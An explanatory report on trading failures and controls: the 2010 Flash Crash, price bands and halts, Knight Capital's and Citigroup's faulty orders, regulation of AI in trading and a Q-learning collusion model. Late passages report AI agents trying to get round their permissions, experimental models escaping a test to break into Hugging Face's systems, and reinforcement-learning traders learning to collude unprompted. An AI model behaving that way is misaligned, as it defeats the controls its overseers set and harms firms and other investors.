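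A price limit would have broken this loop. The program could, for example, have stopped selling whenever the E-mini fell 1% in five minutes. The company would then have carried more risk on its shares for longer.

### Shares for a penny

At about 2:45, as the E-mini was reaching its low, a second shortage of buyers developed in individual stocks. Many market-making programs were built to pause when prices moved too far. Their owners then had to work out whether the prices were real, how much money they had lost and whether the exchanges would cancel trades. Some went back to trading by hand, but with volume up nearly tenfold they could cover only a few stocks. Others widened their spreads or left the market. Each pause was prudent, but so many firms paused at once that hardly any buyers were left.

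Meanwhile, sell orders kept arriving. Many came from small investors' stop-loss orders, which tell a broker to sell if a share falls to a set price. Dealers who would normally have bought these investors' shares sent the orders to the exchanges instead. Some of the orders met only stub quotes, which are quotes at absurd prices that market makers posted to satisfy a rule requiring them to always quote a price. Shares of some well-known companies traded for a penny, and others for $100,000.

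These prices were rare. About 2 billion shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00, over 98% of them within 10% of their 2:40 price. But more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, took place at least 60% away from that price. The exchanges and the industry's own regulator, FINRA, cancelled all of those trades that evening. Trades below the 60% threshold stood, including those in which a seller got 55% less than the 2:40 price. Trading firms complained that they could not tell in advance which trades would stand. A firm that bought a falling share and sold something else to offset the risk could have the first trade cancelled and still be bound by the second, which gave it another reason to stay out of the market.

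### What the fast traders did

*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) uses confidential records of every E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before, covering more than 15,000 accounts. Among accounts that traded throughout the day but kept small holdings, it classes the 16 busiest as high-frequency traders and the rest as market makers. It bases these categories only on the three earlier days, so a firm's behaviour in the crash could not affect its category.

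High-frequency traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts during the four days. Together with the market makers, they never held more than 6,000, so they could not absorb a sale of 75,000. Most of the excess went to traders who could hold more, probably because they were selling shares at the same time to offset the risk. Those sales spread the fall from the futures market to the share market.

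The researchers then compared, second by second, how each group's holdings moved with the price. Market makers usually bought as the price fell. Over very short periods, high-frequency traders bought as it rose and sold as it fell, partly by picking off outdated offers. Their pattern did not change significantly during the crash, although the market makers' did. The fastest firms in the E-mini therefore kept trading as usual, which did not help sellers who needed a buyer to hold contracts for ten minutes.

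Kirilenko and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison cannot show how the price would have moved without high-frequency traders, because holdings and prices affect each other. The 2014 revision of their working paper, *The Flash Crash* (2010), concluded more directly that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by demanding to trade immediately, ahead of others.

### The dispute over the cause

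The official report did not name the seller, but the press widely identified it as Waddell & Reed, a fund manager in Kansas. In a statement quoted by CNNMoney (2010), the firm called itself a "bona fide hedger" and said it had not intended to disrupt the market. CME Group (2010) defended the sale by pointing out that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's volume, that more than half were sold while the price was rising, and that the seller made under 5% of all sales in the three and a half minutes before the low.

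CME had an interest in defending its market, but its figures fit the official ones. The program sold about 35,000 contracts before the low, which leaves about 40,000 for the recovery. One would also expect a share below 5% when volume is growing quickly, because the program based its sales on the previous minute's volume. If volume doubles from 10,000 to 20,000 contracts, sales of 900 are 9% of the old volume but only 4.5% of the new.

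CME's percentages compare the sale with all trading, including contracts that fast traders were passing back and forth. A better comparison is with the investors who were adding to or reducing their holdings. Between 2:32 and 2:45, the sellers among them sold more than 80,000 contracts net, and the buyers bought about 50,000. Without the 35,000 contracts the program sold, their buying and selling would have been roughly in balance if everyone else had behaved the same way. Others might have behaved differently, but the sale is hard to dismiss as minor.

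In 2015 the US authorities also accused Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from London, of contributing to the crash. According to CFTC (2015), he used a program on more than 400 trading days to place large sell orders and cancel nearly all of them before anyone could accept them. This is a form of spoofing, which means misleading other traders with orders one does not intend to fill. A large number of sell orders suggests that the price is about to fall. According to the criminal complaint, as quoted by the brokerage Themis Trading, his orders made up 20–29% of all E-mini sell orders from 11:17 a.m. to 1:40 p.m. on 6 May. Those appear to be Chicago times, which would mean he stopped at 2:40 p.m. in New York, just before the steepest fall.

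Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 and, according to the U.S. Department of Justice, admitted gains of at least $12.8 million. He also admitted the allegations in the CFTC's complaint as part of a settlement (CFTC, 2016). In 2020, a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention. He had already spent four months in jail and, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020), given "extraordinary cooperation" in identifying other offenders.

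The CFTC's head of enforcement called Sarao a significant factor in the market's imbalance, which was one of the main conditions for the crash, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. This is a much weaker claim than saying he caused the crash. He ran his program on hundreds of days without a crash, just as the fund company had once sold 75,000 contracts without one. The best explanation is that a sale with no price limit, in a market already short of buyers, overwhelmed traders who would hold only small positions. Sarao's orders may have helped drive some of those buyers away. CME Group (2015) responded to his arrest by repeating that the futures market had not caused the crash and that regulators agreed, which is hard to reconcile with an official report whose account of the crash starts with a shortage of buyers in the E-mini.

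### Price bands and market-wide halts

A circuit breaker is a rule that halts or limits trading when prices move beyond a set band. The United States already had one for the whole share market in 2010, but the fall was too small to trigger it. In June 2010 the SEC approved a trial rule for shares in the S&P 500. If a share's price moved 10% within five minutes, trading in it stopped nationwide for five minutes. Regulators also banned stub quotes later that year.

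The trial rule acted only after a share had traded at a bad price, so a single mistaken trade could halt trading in it. In 2013, exchanges began to replace it with "limit up-limit down", which prevents trades outside a price band. Software sets the band around the share's average price over the previous five minutes. For most large companies' shares the band is 5% either way, and for most others 10%, with wider bands for very cheap shares. A large company's share that has averaged $50 can trade only between $47.50 and $52.50. If the best offer to sell falls to $47.50 and stays there for 15 seconds, trading pauses for at least five minutes.

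Because the band follows the recent average, it restrains fast moves but not large ones. A share could lose 20% over an hour without a pause. The market-wide breaker, revised the same year, deals with size by measuring the S&P 500 against the previous day's close:

| Fall in the S&P 500 | Effect |
|---|---|
| 7% | 15-minute halt, if before 3:25 p.m. |
| 13% | Another 15-minute halt, if before 3:25 p.m. |
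| 20% | Trading ends for the day |

With these thresholds, the 2010 crash would probably have set off a 7% halt, because a fall of just over 4% followed by another 5–6% leaves an index about 9% down.

### August 2015 and March 2020

Price bands had their first severe test on the morning of 24 August 2015, after a slump in Chinese shares. SEC staff counted 1,278 trading pauses in 471 shares and exchange-traded products, most of them funds that trade like shares. One large fund that tracks the S&P 500 fell by as much as 26%, but the index itself was never down much more than 5%, so the market-wide circuit breaker did not trigger.

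The pauses seem to have contributed to the confusion. A market maker values a fund from the prices of the shares it holds. When many of those shares have not opened or are paused, the market maker must guess, and it offers a lower price to allow for error. The fund's price then falls below its own band, and trading in the fund pauses too. Some funds reopened only to pause again within minutes. The bands had prevented penny trades, but they were designed for each security separately, even though the securities' prices depend on each other. Exchanges later changed the reopening procedure so that a pause lasts longer if buyers' and sellers' prices are still too far apart.

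The 7% halt was first used in March 2020, as the coronavirus spread. It triggered four times in eight trading days:

| Date | Time of halt | S&P 500 at the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | −5.2% |

Trading resumed in an orderly way each time, and the index never reached the 13% threshold. But on three of the four days it closed below the level at which it had halted. In 2010 the price had fallen because buyers were briefly missing, and they came back when trading stopped. In March 2020 investors had good reason to think that companies were worth less, so a fifteen-minute halt could only postpone the fall.

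Price bands also depend on correct data. On 3 June 2024 a fault in the system that publishes US share prices led to wrong bands and dozens of trading pauses at the New York Stock Exchange. Berkshire Hathaway's most expensive shares, worth more than $600,000 each, appeared to have lost over 99% of their value, and the exchange cancelled the mistaken trades.

### The rush to sell before a halt

Some economists argue that halts can cause the falls they are meant to stop. Suppose the index is down 6.5% and a fund must raise cash by the end of the day. It may sell now for fear that a halt at 7% will lock it in. If enough funds do the same, the index reaches 7%, though it might have steadied without the prospect of a halt. Economists call this the magnet effect. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam modeled it formally in 1994, and in later models, investors who have borrowed to buy shares have the most reason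 to sell early.

On 4 January 2016 China introduced a scheme that halted share trading for 15 minutes when its main index of large companies fell 5% and closed the market for the day when it fell 7%. Both limits were reached that day. On 7 January the index reached the 7% limit within about two minutes of trading restarting after the first halt, and regulators suspended the scheme that night. Because the limits were only two percentage points apart, anyone still holding shares after the first halt could expect to be unable to sell very soon. Chinese shares were falling for other reasons too, but the speed of the fall after trading restarted is difficult to explain without the scheme.

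The American thresholds are six points or more apart, which should weaken the magnet effect. An exchange-led working group that reviewed March 2020 found no significant magnet effect, but that month was a poor test. On 16 March the halt came about a second after the opening, before anyone could have rushed to trade ahead of it, and on two other days it came within about five minutes. The market took a long time to reach the threshold only on 18 March.

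### Liquidation without a halt: crypto in October 2025

Cryptocurrencies trade around the clock on many separate exchanges, and no rule halts trading on all of them at once. On 10 October 2025 President Trump announced an additional 100% tariff on Chinese imports. Bitcoin fell from about $122,000 to around $105,000 within hours, and many smaller coins lost more than half their value. According to the data company CoinGlass, exchanges force-closed more than $19 billion of positions over 24 hours on 10 and 11 October, the largest such total on record. That figure is the size of the positions, not the amount traders lost.

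Software carried out these sales under rules that traders had accepted when they opened their accounts. A trader who puts up $1,000 to hold $10,000 of bitcoin futures loses the whole deposit if the price falls 10%. To avoid lending her money, the exchange automatically sells her position after a slightly smaller fall, perhaps 9%. That sale pushes the price down towards the level at which the software sells the next trader's position. Like the selling program of 2010, the software sold more as the market got worse, though it responded to price rather than volume.

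When forced sales could not cover the losses, several exchanges used automatic deleveraging, in which software closes the profitable positions of other traders. A trader who had bet against one coin to offset a holding of another could lose that protection during the crash. At Binance, the largest exchange, a token designed to be worth a dollar fell to about 65 cents, while it stayed close to a dollar elsewhere. Binance valued the token as collateral at the price on its own exchange, so traders who had pledged it also faced forced sales. The company later paid about $283 million in compensation.

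A halt might have given traders time to add money to their accounts and buyers time to check prices on other exchanges. But a halt on one exchange would have sent its sellers to the others. An exchange that stops forced sales while prices keep falling elsewhere also takes on the losses itself. The American rules work because they bind every stock exchange, and no authority can impose a common halt on crypto exchanges in dozens of countries.

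## Knight Capital and Citigroup: faulty orders and the controls on trading firms

A trading halt takes effect only after prices have moved, but the firm sending a faulty order can stop it before then. Pre-trade controls automatically block orders that exceed a price, size or credit limit before they reach the market. Kill switches stop a trading program and cancel its outstanding orders at once. These safeguards failed at Knight Capital, an American broker, in 2012, when a software update led to faulty orders, and at Citigroup's London trading business in 2022, when someone typed a number into the wrong box.

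### A retired program on the eighth server

Knight's trading, for itself and for customers, made up about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its systems, SMARS, received large "parent" orders and split them into smaller "child" orders, which it sent to exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how SMARS failed. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

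On 1 August 2012 the New York Stock Exchange was due to start a new program for small investors' orders, and Knight wrote new code so that its customers could take part. The code was meant to replace a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. The programmers also reused an old flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order. The flag would send an order to the exchange's new program if the server had the new code, but would start Power Peg if the server still had the old code.

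Power Peg originally counted the shares traded for each parent order and stopped when the order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of SMARS and did not retest Power Peg. After the move, Power Peg would keep sending orders indefinitely if anyone started it again.

Knight installed the new code in a staged release starting on 27 July. This means an update goes to a few machines first and to the rest only if those keep working. Makers of security software use the same precaution. Knight's staged release probably could not have revealed this fault, because the exchange's program had not started and no live orders carried the flag yet. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and Knight did not require a second person to check the work.

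When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth started Power Peg. Another part of Knight's systems recorded that the parent orders were complete but did not pass this information to SMARS. SMARS made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 parent orders in about 45 minutes, roughly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up holding $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own and would have to buy back. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

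In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading while the price moved by more than 10%. Other investors trading those shares got a better or worse price than they would have otherwise.

### Why staff could not stop it for 45 minutes

The first warnings came at about 8:01 a.m., when SMARS began to process some early orders and an internal system sent out emails that named SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". A group of staff received 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Nobody used them to find the fault after the market opened either.

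Senior staff noticed at the market's opening that a large position was building up in an account where Knight put trades that its systems could not match to an order. The account had a limit of $2 million, but no software stopped orders when the account exceeded it. If the position grew at a steady rate, it passed the limit within the first second. The monitoring screen showed positions without their limits, sent no alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. Because the account collected trades from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where the trades came from.

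Knight had no procedure for such an emergency, so its technology team looked for the fault while SMARS kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, the team removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, a natural first step when a system fails on the day of an update. This made things worse, because those servers still contained Power Peg, and incoming orders with the flag now started it there as well.

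The staff could have disconnected SMARS without knowing what was wrong, but they had no guidance on when to do so, and disconnecting it would also have interrupted genuine customer orders. Bainbridge's view that failures unfolding within seconds need an automatic response fits this case, because people saw the symptom almost immediately but took 45 minutes to stop it.

SMARS had no check that compared the orders going out with the orders coming in. Such a check could have been simple. If a customer orders 500 shares, a program can add up the child orders and automatically block any that would take the total above 500.

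Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the Market Access Rule. By then Knight's parent company had combined with another trading firm, GETCO.

### What the law requires of trading firms

The SEC adopted the Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5) in November 2010, and most of it applied from July 2011, more than a year before Knight's failure. It covers brokers and dealers with direct access to exchanges. Their controls must be "reasonably designed" to block orders that would take a customer or the firm over a preset credit or capital limit, orders with a mistaken price or size, and orders that appear to be duplicates. The firm must review its controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply.

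In the European Union, the equivalent duties come from Article 17 of MiFID II, the main EU law on investment firms and markets, and from a detailed technical standard known as RTS 6. Britain has kept its own version of the standard since leaving the EU. RTS 6 lists five pre-trade controls, as ESMA explains in a briefing reproduced in RegAlert's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026):

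| Control | What it does |
|---|---|
| Price collar | Blocks an order whose price is too far from the market price |
| Maximum order value | Blocks an order worth too much money |
| Maximum order volume | Blocks an order for too many shares |
| Message limit | Caps how many orders, changes and cancellations a firm sends |
| Repeated execution throttle | Switches off a strategy after a set number of repeated trades, until a person restarts it |

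A throttle of this kind would probably have stopped Power Peg early.

Firms must also test their algorithms before using them and after any material change. Their systems must be able to handle twice the highest volume of the past six months. While an algorithm is trading, both the trader in charge and an independent risk team must monitor it. Firms need a kill switch that can immediately cancel all their unexecuted orders, and they must assess their own compliance in writing every year.

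Both sets of rules let each firm set its own limits. This is sensible, since a limit that suits a small broker would halt a large market maker's trading. But a firm can have every required control and still set its limits too high to stop a serious mistake.

### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

On the morning of 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of the risk from a client's trade. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) reports that a spreadsheet tool for building such orders was unavailable, so the trader entered the sale directly into the firm's order system. The system had separate boxes for the value of the sale and the number of units of a share index, and the trader typed 58 million into the units box. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the system created a "basket" of orders to sell $444 billion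 of shares in 349 stocks.

Several fields on the screen showed the true total, but the trader checked only a different field, which normally showed the number of units multiplied by the previous day's closing price. The data feed for that price was down, so the system used −1 instead and the field showed −58,000,000, which looked like a sale of the intended size.

A pop-up window then listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Some reported hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, but most reported soft blocks, which the trader could dismiss all together with one click. A warning about the basket's total value might have revealed the mistake, but it showed no total because market data was missing. The trader dismissed the soft blocks without reading the whole list. A final box showed about $196 billion of orders still to be sent, and the trader clicked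 "OK".

| What happened to the orders | Number of stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Cancelled by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Not accepted by the trading system, because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Passed to the execution algorithm | 284 | $189 billion |
| Suspended by other controls after selling had begun | 242 | $163 billion |
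| Never suspended | 42 | About $25 billion |

The algorithm was a VWAP program, so it was set to spread the sales over the rest of the day. It worked as intended, which greatly limited the damage. By the time the trader cancelled the basket at 9:10, about 14 minutes after sending it, the program had sold $1.4 billion of shares, 24 times the intended amount.

Within five minutes of the first sales, an index of European shares outside Britain was just over 4% below its previous close. The fall lasted only a few minutes. The FCA says only that the fall "coincided" with Citigroup's sales, but the timing makes them the obvious explanation. Citigroup lost $48 million.

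Two teams should have caught the error. The first, which normally monitored these trades, was on leave and had handed over eight minutes earlier to a desk that mainly looked after outside clients' orders. That desk received 284 alerts about unusually large orders and did not pass them on. As the market fell, its staff called other trading desks and checked the news to find out why. The second team's software filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. The team emailed the desk at 9:31, twenty minutes after the trader had cancelled the orders, and followed up four hours later when nobody had replied.

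The trader was the first to spot the mistake, at 9:07, on a screen that showed the desk's overall risk. Cancelling the basket took several attempts. A faster kill switch might have saved two or three minutes, but nobody noticed the mistake for the first ten minutes.

The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million. It took 15% of the £480.8 million that the desks using this order system had earned since May 2013, reduced the result by 45% for factors such as the firm's repairs and cooperation, and then gave a 30% discount for settling. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and the largest investment firms, separately fined the firm £33.9 million. This was the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the PRA.

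### Why the controls failed although rules were in force

Both firms had controls, but in places where they missed the error. Knight checked orders before they entered SMARS, and the fault was inside SMARS. Citigroup's hard blocks applied to each stock separately, with a limit of $2 billion per order, so the basket could contain hundreds of orders just below that limit. Its New York desk had had a hard block on the total value of a basket since May 2013, most recently set at $4 billion, but the London desk had no such block. London blocked any order for more than 95% of a share's average daily volume, but only if the order bypassed the trading algorithms. According to the FCA, either of these blocks would have stopped the whole basket if it had applied to the London desk's algorithmic orders.

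Gaps like these are hard to find by testing one system at a time. Citigroup tested that way, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), and it never tested the full path of a large mistaken order from the trader's screen to an exchange.

Limits also become outdated. One of Citigroup's controls suspended trading in a share once its price had moved by a set percentage since the order arrived. In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, staff raised this threshold from 5% to 15%. Nobody reviewed it again until after the error on 2 May 2022, when the control suspended only eight orders.

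Both firms also relied on warnings that people had good reason to ignore. The emails at Knight were not meant to be alerts, so staff did not read them. At Citigroup, a trader involved in a smaller incident in November 2020 had clicked through a similar pop-up and said traders saw it often. Three months earlier, the firm's internal auditors had reported that nobody monitored how traders overrode soft blocks. The auditors warned that mistaken orders could go through and disrupt the market.

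Knight's compliance department treated the Market Access Rule partly as a checklist. Before the rule took effect, the department listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but it did not consider what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned. In March 2012, the chief executive certified that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, without noticing that this was different from certifying that its controls did comply.

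Earlier accidents had given both firms a chance to look for wider problems. In October 2011 one of Knight's desks used leftover test data to quote prices to the market, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether others could send faulty orders. In May 2021, nine years after Knight's similar failure in 2012, a Citigroup system sent more than a million orders for a single share, at about 600 a second. Staff had asked for a redundant check to be removed, and a software bug had also switched off the control that blocked duplicate orders. Citigroup corrected the fault within two days.

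The PRA repeatedly criticised Citigroup's trading controls between 2018 and 2022. In August 2020 it wrote to firms, including Citigroup, about the importance of hard and soft blocks on large trades. Citigroup's own review in March 2021 found weaknesses in all eleven areas that the PRA had raised. The PRA says Citigroup fixed a significant majority of the problems its auditors and compliance staff had identified during those years. But despite the PRA's general warnings, Citigroup did not add the missing limit on baskets until after the crash. It then did so within eleven days, so technical difficulty can hardly explain why the London desk had gone without one for nine years.

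The controls arguably mostly worked, since less than 1% of the mistaken basket was sold, but at the last step sales were limited mainly by the slow schedule of the algorithm the trader happened to choose. A program designed to sell quickly could have sold far more in 14 minutes.

### How well firms comply now

In August 2025 the FCA published its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), which examined how principal trading firms, companies that trade with their own money, comply with RTS 6. The review covered only ten firms and did not cover big banks like Citigroup. *FCA*, by the law firm CMS, reports that most of the firms understood their obligations well but that their level of compliance varied considerably, even allowing for differences in size and complexity. Global Trading's *FCA flags gaps in algo governance, testing and surveillance* says that governance had improved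 since the FCA's previous review in 2018, but that the regulator still found material weaknesses in testing, compliance oversight and the detection of market abuse. Linklaters' *FCA finds shortcomings in algorithmic trading controls* also mentions out-of-date policies. According to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), the FCA required two of the ten firms to provide attestations, which are formal assurances that a firm will fix the problems.

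The situation in the EU is similar. In 2024, ESMA and national regulators jointly examined firms' pre-trade controls in response to what ESMA calls the 2022 flash crash in the Nordics, almost certainly the fall in share prices on 2 May. They found that most firms had such controls, but that practices differed and were not always robust.

ESMA's briefing of February 2026 followed from that work, and much of it seems to address the failures in the two cases. It says a firm should limit the parent order as well as each child order, and should add up the child orders so that a program caught in a loop cannot exceed the original total, a check that SMARS lacked. Overriding a soft block should take some effort, such as typing the order in again, and repeated warnings should alert the monitoring staff. A block that a trader or the trading desk can override does not count as a hard block. The briefing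 also asks firms to record how often each control is triggered and to update their limits as markets change. However, ESMA (2026) describes the document as non-binding, so its effect depends on whether national regulators adopt these expectations.

### What regulators expect of AI in trading

Neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 mentions AI, but ESMA's briefing applies their existing duties to it. Firms should cover their use of AI in the annual self-assessment, and retraining a model may count as a material change that requires new tests. If a firm adjusts a model a little every week, no single adjustment may seem important enough to test, yet after a year the model may behave quite differently. ESMA asks firms to watch for such gradual changes.

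The existing rules also require compliance staff to have at least a general understanding of how the firm's algorithms work. ESMA concludes that the algorithms should be explainable and that the firm must be able to explain how AI affects their decisions. This is difficult for a learned model with millions of internal numbers, and ESMA does not specify in the briefing how detailed the explanation must be. The EU's AI Act adds little for now because it does not class trading as a high-risk use, although the list of high-risk uses is open to review every year.

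Some firms use AI only to predict prices or generate trading signals, which they pass to an ordinary algorithm that places the orders. ESMA says that firms should consider the risks of such signals when they set their pre-trade controls. One such control, a limit on order size, works the same way whether a person, a fixed rule or a neural network chose the size. But it doesn't block unwise orders that are within the limit, so a model could still lose a lot of money by placing many of them. Limits on the firm's total position are therefore just as important.

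A firm can't avoid these duties by having a person approve each order. ESMA interprets algorithmic trading to include cases where a trader must authorise what the software has set before the order goes out, so the duties cover more than delegated decisions. Citigroup's error is a good argument for this broader rule, because it happened even though the trader clicked to approve the basket three times.

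## Learning algorithms and AI agents in trading

Many trading firms use learned models, but mostly for narrow predictions. *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024) cites a Dutch regulator's survey of firms that trade with their own money. Most of their models were regressions, which fit a fairly simple formula to past data such as order sizes, price trends and volatility. Jonathan Hall was then an external member of the Financial Policy Committee, the Bank of England body that watches for threats to the whole financial system. He added that firms use more complex models to find new trading signals, which they then feed into traditional algorithms whose behaviour is easier to predict.

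Two newer kinds of software could choose the trades themselves. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, which in trading is profit. An AI agent could read the news, form a view of a company and buy its shares. Advisor Perspectives (2026) contrasts both with older trading programs, which follow fixed rules.

### What the 2026 surveys found

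On 26 October 2026 the Bank of England and the FCA published their fourth survey of AI in British finance. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded, and 105 completed the full survey, which included the detailed questions about agents. Of those 105, 80% had deployed AI agents and another 14% planned to do so within a year.

| What the agents do | Share of the 105 firms |
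|---|---|
| Support decisions | 80% |
| Carry out actions within preset rules | 46% |
| Act with some autonomy, but need human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time | 2% |
| Sensitive tasks such as executing trades or initiating payments, including plans for the coming year | At most 9% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a firm can run several kinds of agent. An agent that acts within preset rules without asking anyone first is already making delegated decisions, so the 46% is a better guide to how many firms delegate some decisions to agents. The 2% is a better guide to how many let agents decide what to do in the first place.

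The survey cannot show how common agents are on trading desks. Its sample includes insurers and other firms for which trading may be a minor activity, so the share using agents could be low overall but much higher among specialist trading firms. Legal 500 points out that the results describe only the firms that took part. The share of respondents using AI rose from 75% in 2024 to 86%, but the respondents and the questions also changed, so the rise is hard to interpret. The figures for systems, rather than firms, depend heavily on a few large companies. According to Lewis Silkin, ten respondents ran 43% of all the AI systems in the survey and 62% of those that firms considered most important.

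Firms also rely more on outside suppliers. Third-party systems made up 39% of the total, up from 33% in 2024, and 53% of the most important ones, up from 35%. The three largest cloud and computing providers accounted for 79% of the relationships that firms reported with such companies, and the three largest providers of access to AI models accounted for 54% of theirs. For systems they had built themselves, 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding, but only 24% did so for systems they had bought, where most relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts instead. In trading, a supplier can change a model without the firm's involvement, and the firm may then not know that its algorithms need testing again.

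Other surveys give different figures because they measure different things. Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank (ECB), cited a 2026 survey in which 5% of asset managers gave AI autonomous or semi-autonomous authority over investment recommendations or trades, The Brussels Times reports. The share that lets AI trade alone is probably smaller, since the 5% includes recommendations. A Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey found that 52% of finance firms used agentic AI, according to CNA's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, but that figure counts any use, such as research or writing code.

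### Why trading firms keep this decision from agents

JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs and the hedge funds Citadel and Bridgewater say they bar their AI agents from deciding trades on their own, according to the Vietnamese news site Báo Mới's *AI trong ngành tài chính*. Financial firms have let programs send orders for decades, but those older programs make narrow decisions that people can test in advance, such as when to buy the next 100 shares. An agent that could choose the share, the amount and the moment would be much harder to test.

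Agents also offer little advantage in high-speed trading, where existing software is strongest. A language model usually takes a second or more to answer, and the races on the London Stock Exchange were over in millionths of a second. Agents are more useful for slower work, such as reading company reports. A person can check the results before anyone trades on them, and the firm keeps most of the benefit. *Citadel Securities, Two Sigma and Bridgewater Detail AI Use Cases* (Robinson, 2026) reports that firms described uses of this kind at a conference in October 2026. Bridgewater uses AI to suggest research questions, and Citadel Securities uses it to flag internal projects that may run into trouble.

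Legal responsibility is another reason for caution. Hall argues that a manager who chooses a complex model over a simpler one is responsible for whatever the complex model does differently. The manager cannot excuse a loss by saying that the model departed from a simplified explanation of it. Managers therefore have good reason to prefer models they can understand.

Agents may also evade the limits a firm sets. Ron Minsky, co-head of technology at the trading firm Jane Street, called agents' attempts to get around their permissions a serious security problem, Báo Mới reports. US banks became more cautious after experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Sources quoted in Hindustan Times' *US banks tighten AI agent controls after OpenAI and Hugging Face incidents* said banks had since limited how long their internal agents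 may run and put passwords and activity records out of the agents' reach. No bank had suffered such an incident. The precautions cover agents throughout a bank, but they matter especially on a trading desk, where an agent that evaded a limit could lose a great deal of money before anyone noticed.

Traders think AI agents will not replace them soon, according to *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026). They cite the danger of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but relationships do matter in large trades that two firms negotiate privately.

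The restraint may not last. Lagarde said that most uses of AI still involved little autonomy, but that agents were beginning to take on more discretion in areas such as trading strategies. If one firm made money from such agents, its competitors would find it harder to hold back.

### How programs can learn not to compete

Winston Wei Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated a market in which several reinforcement-learning programs trade on better information than everyone else. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2024), they found that in some conditions the programs earned almost as much as a full cartel would, as Hall explains. The researchers had not instructed the programs to collude, and the programs could not communicate.

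An invented example shows what the programs gain by buying fewer shares. Two programs detect that a share trading at $50.00 is worth $51.20. Every 100 shares they buy raises the price by one cent, and both pay the final price.

| Shares bought | Final price | Profit of program A | Profit of program B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both buy 4,000 | $50.80 | $1,600 | $1,600 |
| Both buy 3,000 | $50.60 | $1,800 | $1,800 |
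| A buys 4,500, B buys 3,000 | $50.75 | $2,025 | $1,350 |

If the programs compete, each buys 4,000 shares, because at that point neither can earn more by changing only its own order. Both earn more if each buys 3,000, but then either one could earn even more by buying 4,500 while the other stayed at 3,000. If the programs traded only once, 3,000 each would therefore not be a stable result.

When the programs meet repeatedly, a large order can also affect later profits. In Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning, a program keeps a score *Q*(*s*, *a*) for each order *a* that it could send in each situation *s*, where the situation might be the last price. After every round it updates the score of the order it sent:

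*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *α*[*r* + *γ* max *Q*(*s*′, ·) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)]

Here *r* is the profit from the round, *s*′ is the situation that follows, and max *Q*(*s*′, ·) is the best score available there. The number *α* sets how quickly scores change, and *γ*, between 0 and 1, sets how much future profit counts. The program usually sends the order with the highest score but occasionally tries another at random. Because the update includes the next situation, an order that earns a lot now but leads to worse rounds gets a lower score.

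The simulated programs came to hold back in two ways. The first requires a market with little noise, where other investors' random orders barely move the price. The last price then shows what the other program did. A price of $50.60 means that both bought 3,000 shares, and $50.75 means that one of them bought more. Suppose that, after some random experiments, both programs tend to buy 4,000 whenever the last price was high. This habit reinforces itself because a program whose rival buys 4,000 earns $1,600 if it also buys 4,000, but only $1,500 if it buys 3,000.

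A program that buys 4,500 shares therefore gains $225 now but loses $200 in each later round of competition. If competition continued indefinitely, those losses would be worth 200*γ*/(1 − *γ*) today, which is more than $225 whenever *γ* is above about 0.53. The larger order then gets the lower score, and both programs keep buying 3,000. Economists call this a price-trigger strategy because an unusual price sets off a period of fierce competition. Human cartels have used the same threat, but here it results from the scores in the two programs' tables.

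In a noisy market, a price of $50.75 may mean only that a pension fund happened to buy, so the trigger does not work. The programs learn to be too conservative instead. If random orders push the price up by another 50 cents, an order for 4,500 shares earns $2,250 less, while one for 3,000 earns $1,500 less. A few unlucky rounds can therefore push the large order's score well below its true value. The program then rarely sends that order again, so it gets few new results that could correct the score. A lucky run does less lasting damage, because the program keeps sending the order and the score soon falls back. Over time, bad luck leads the programs to drop more large orders than small ones. When two programs have this bias, both trade too little, and each profits because the other does so.

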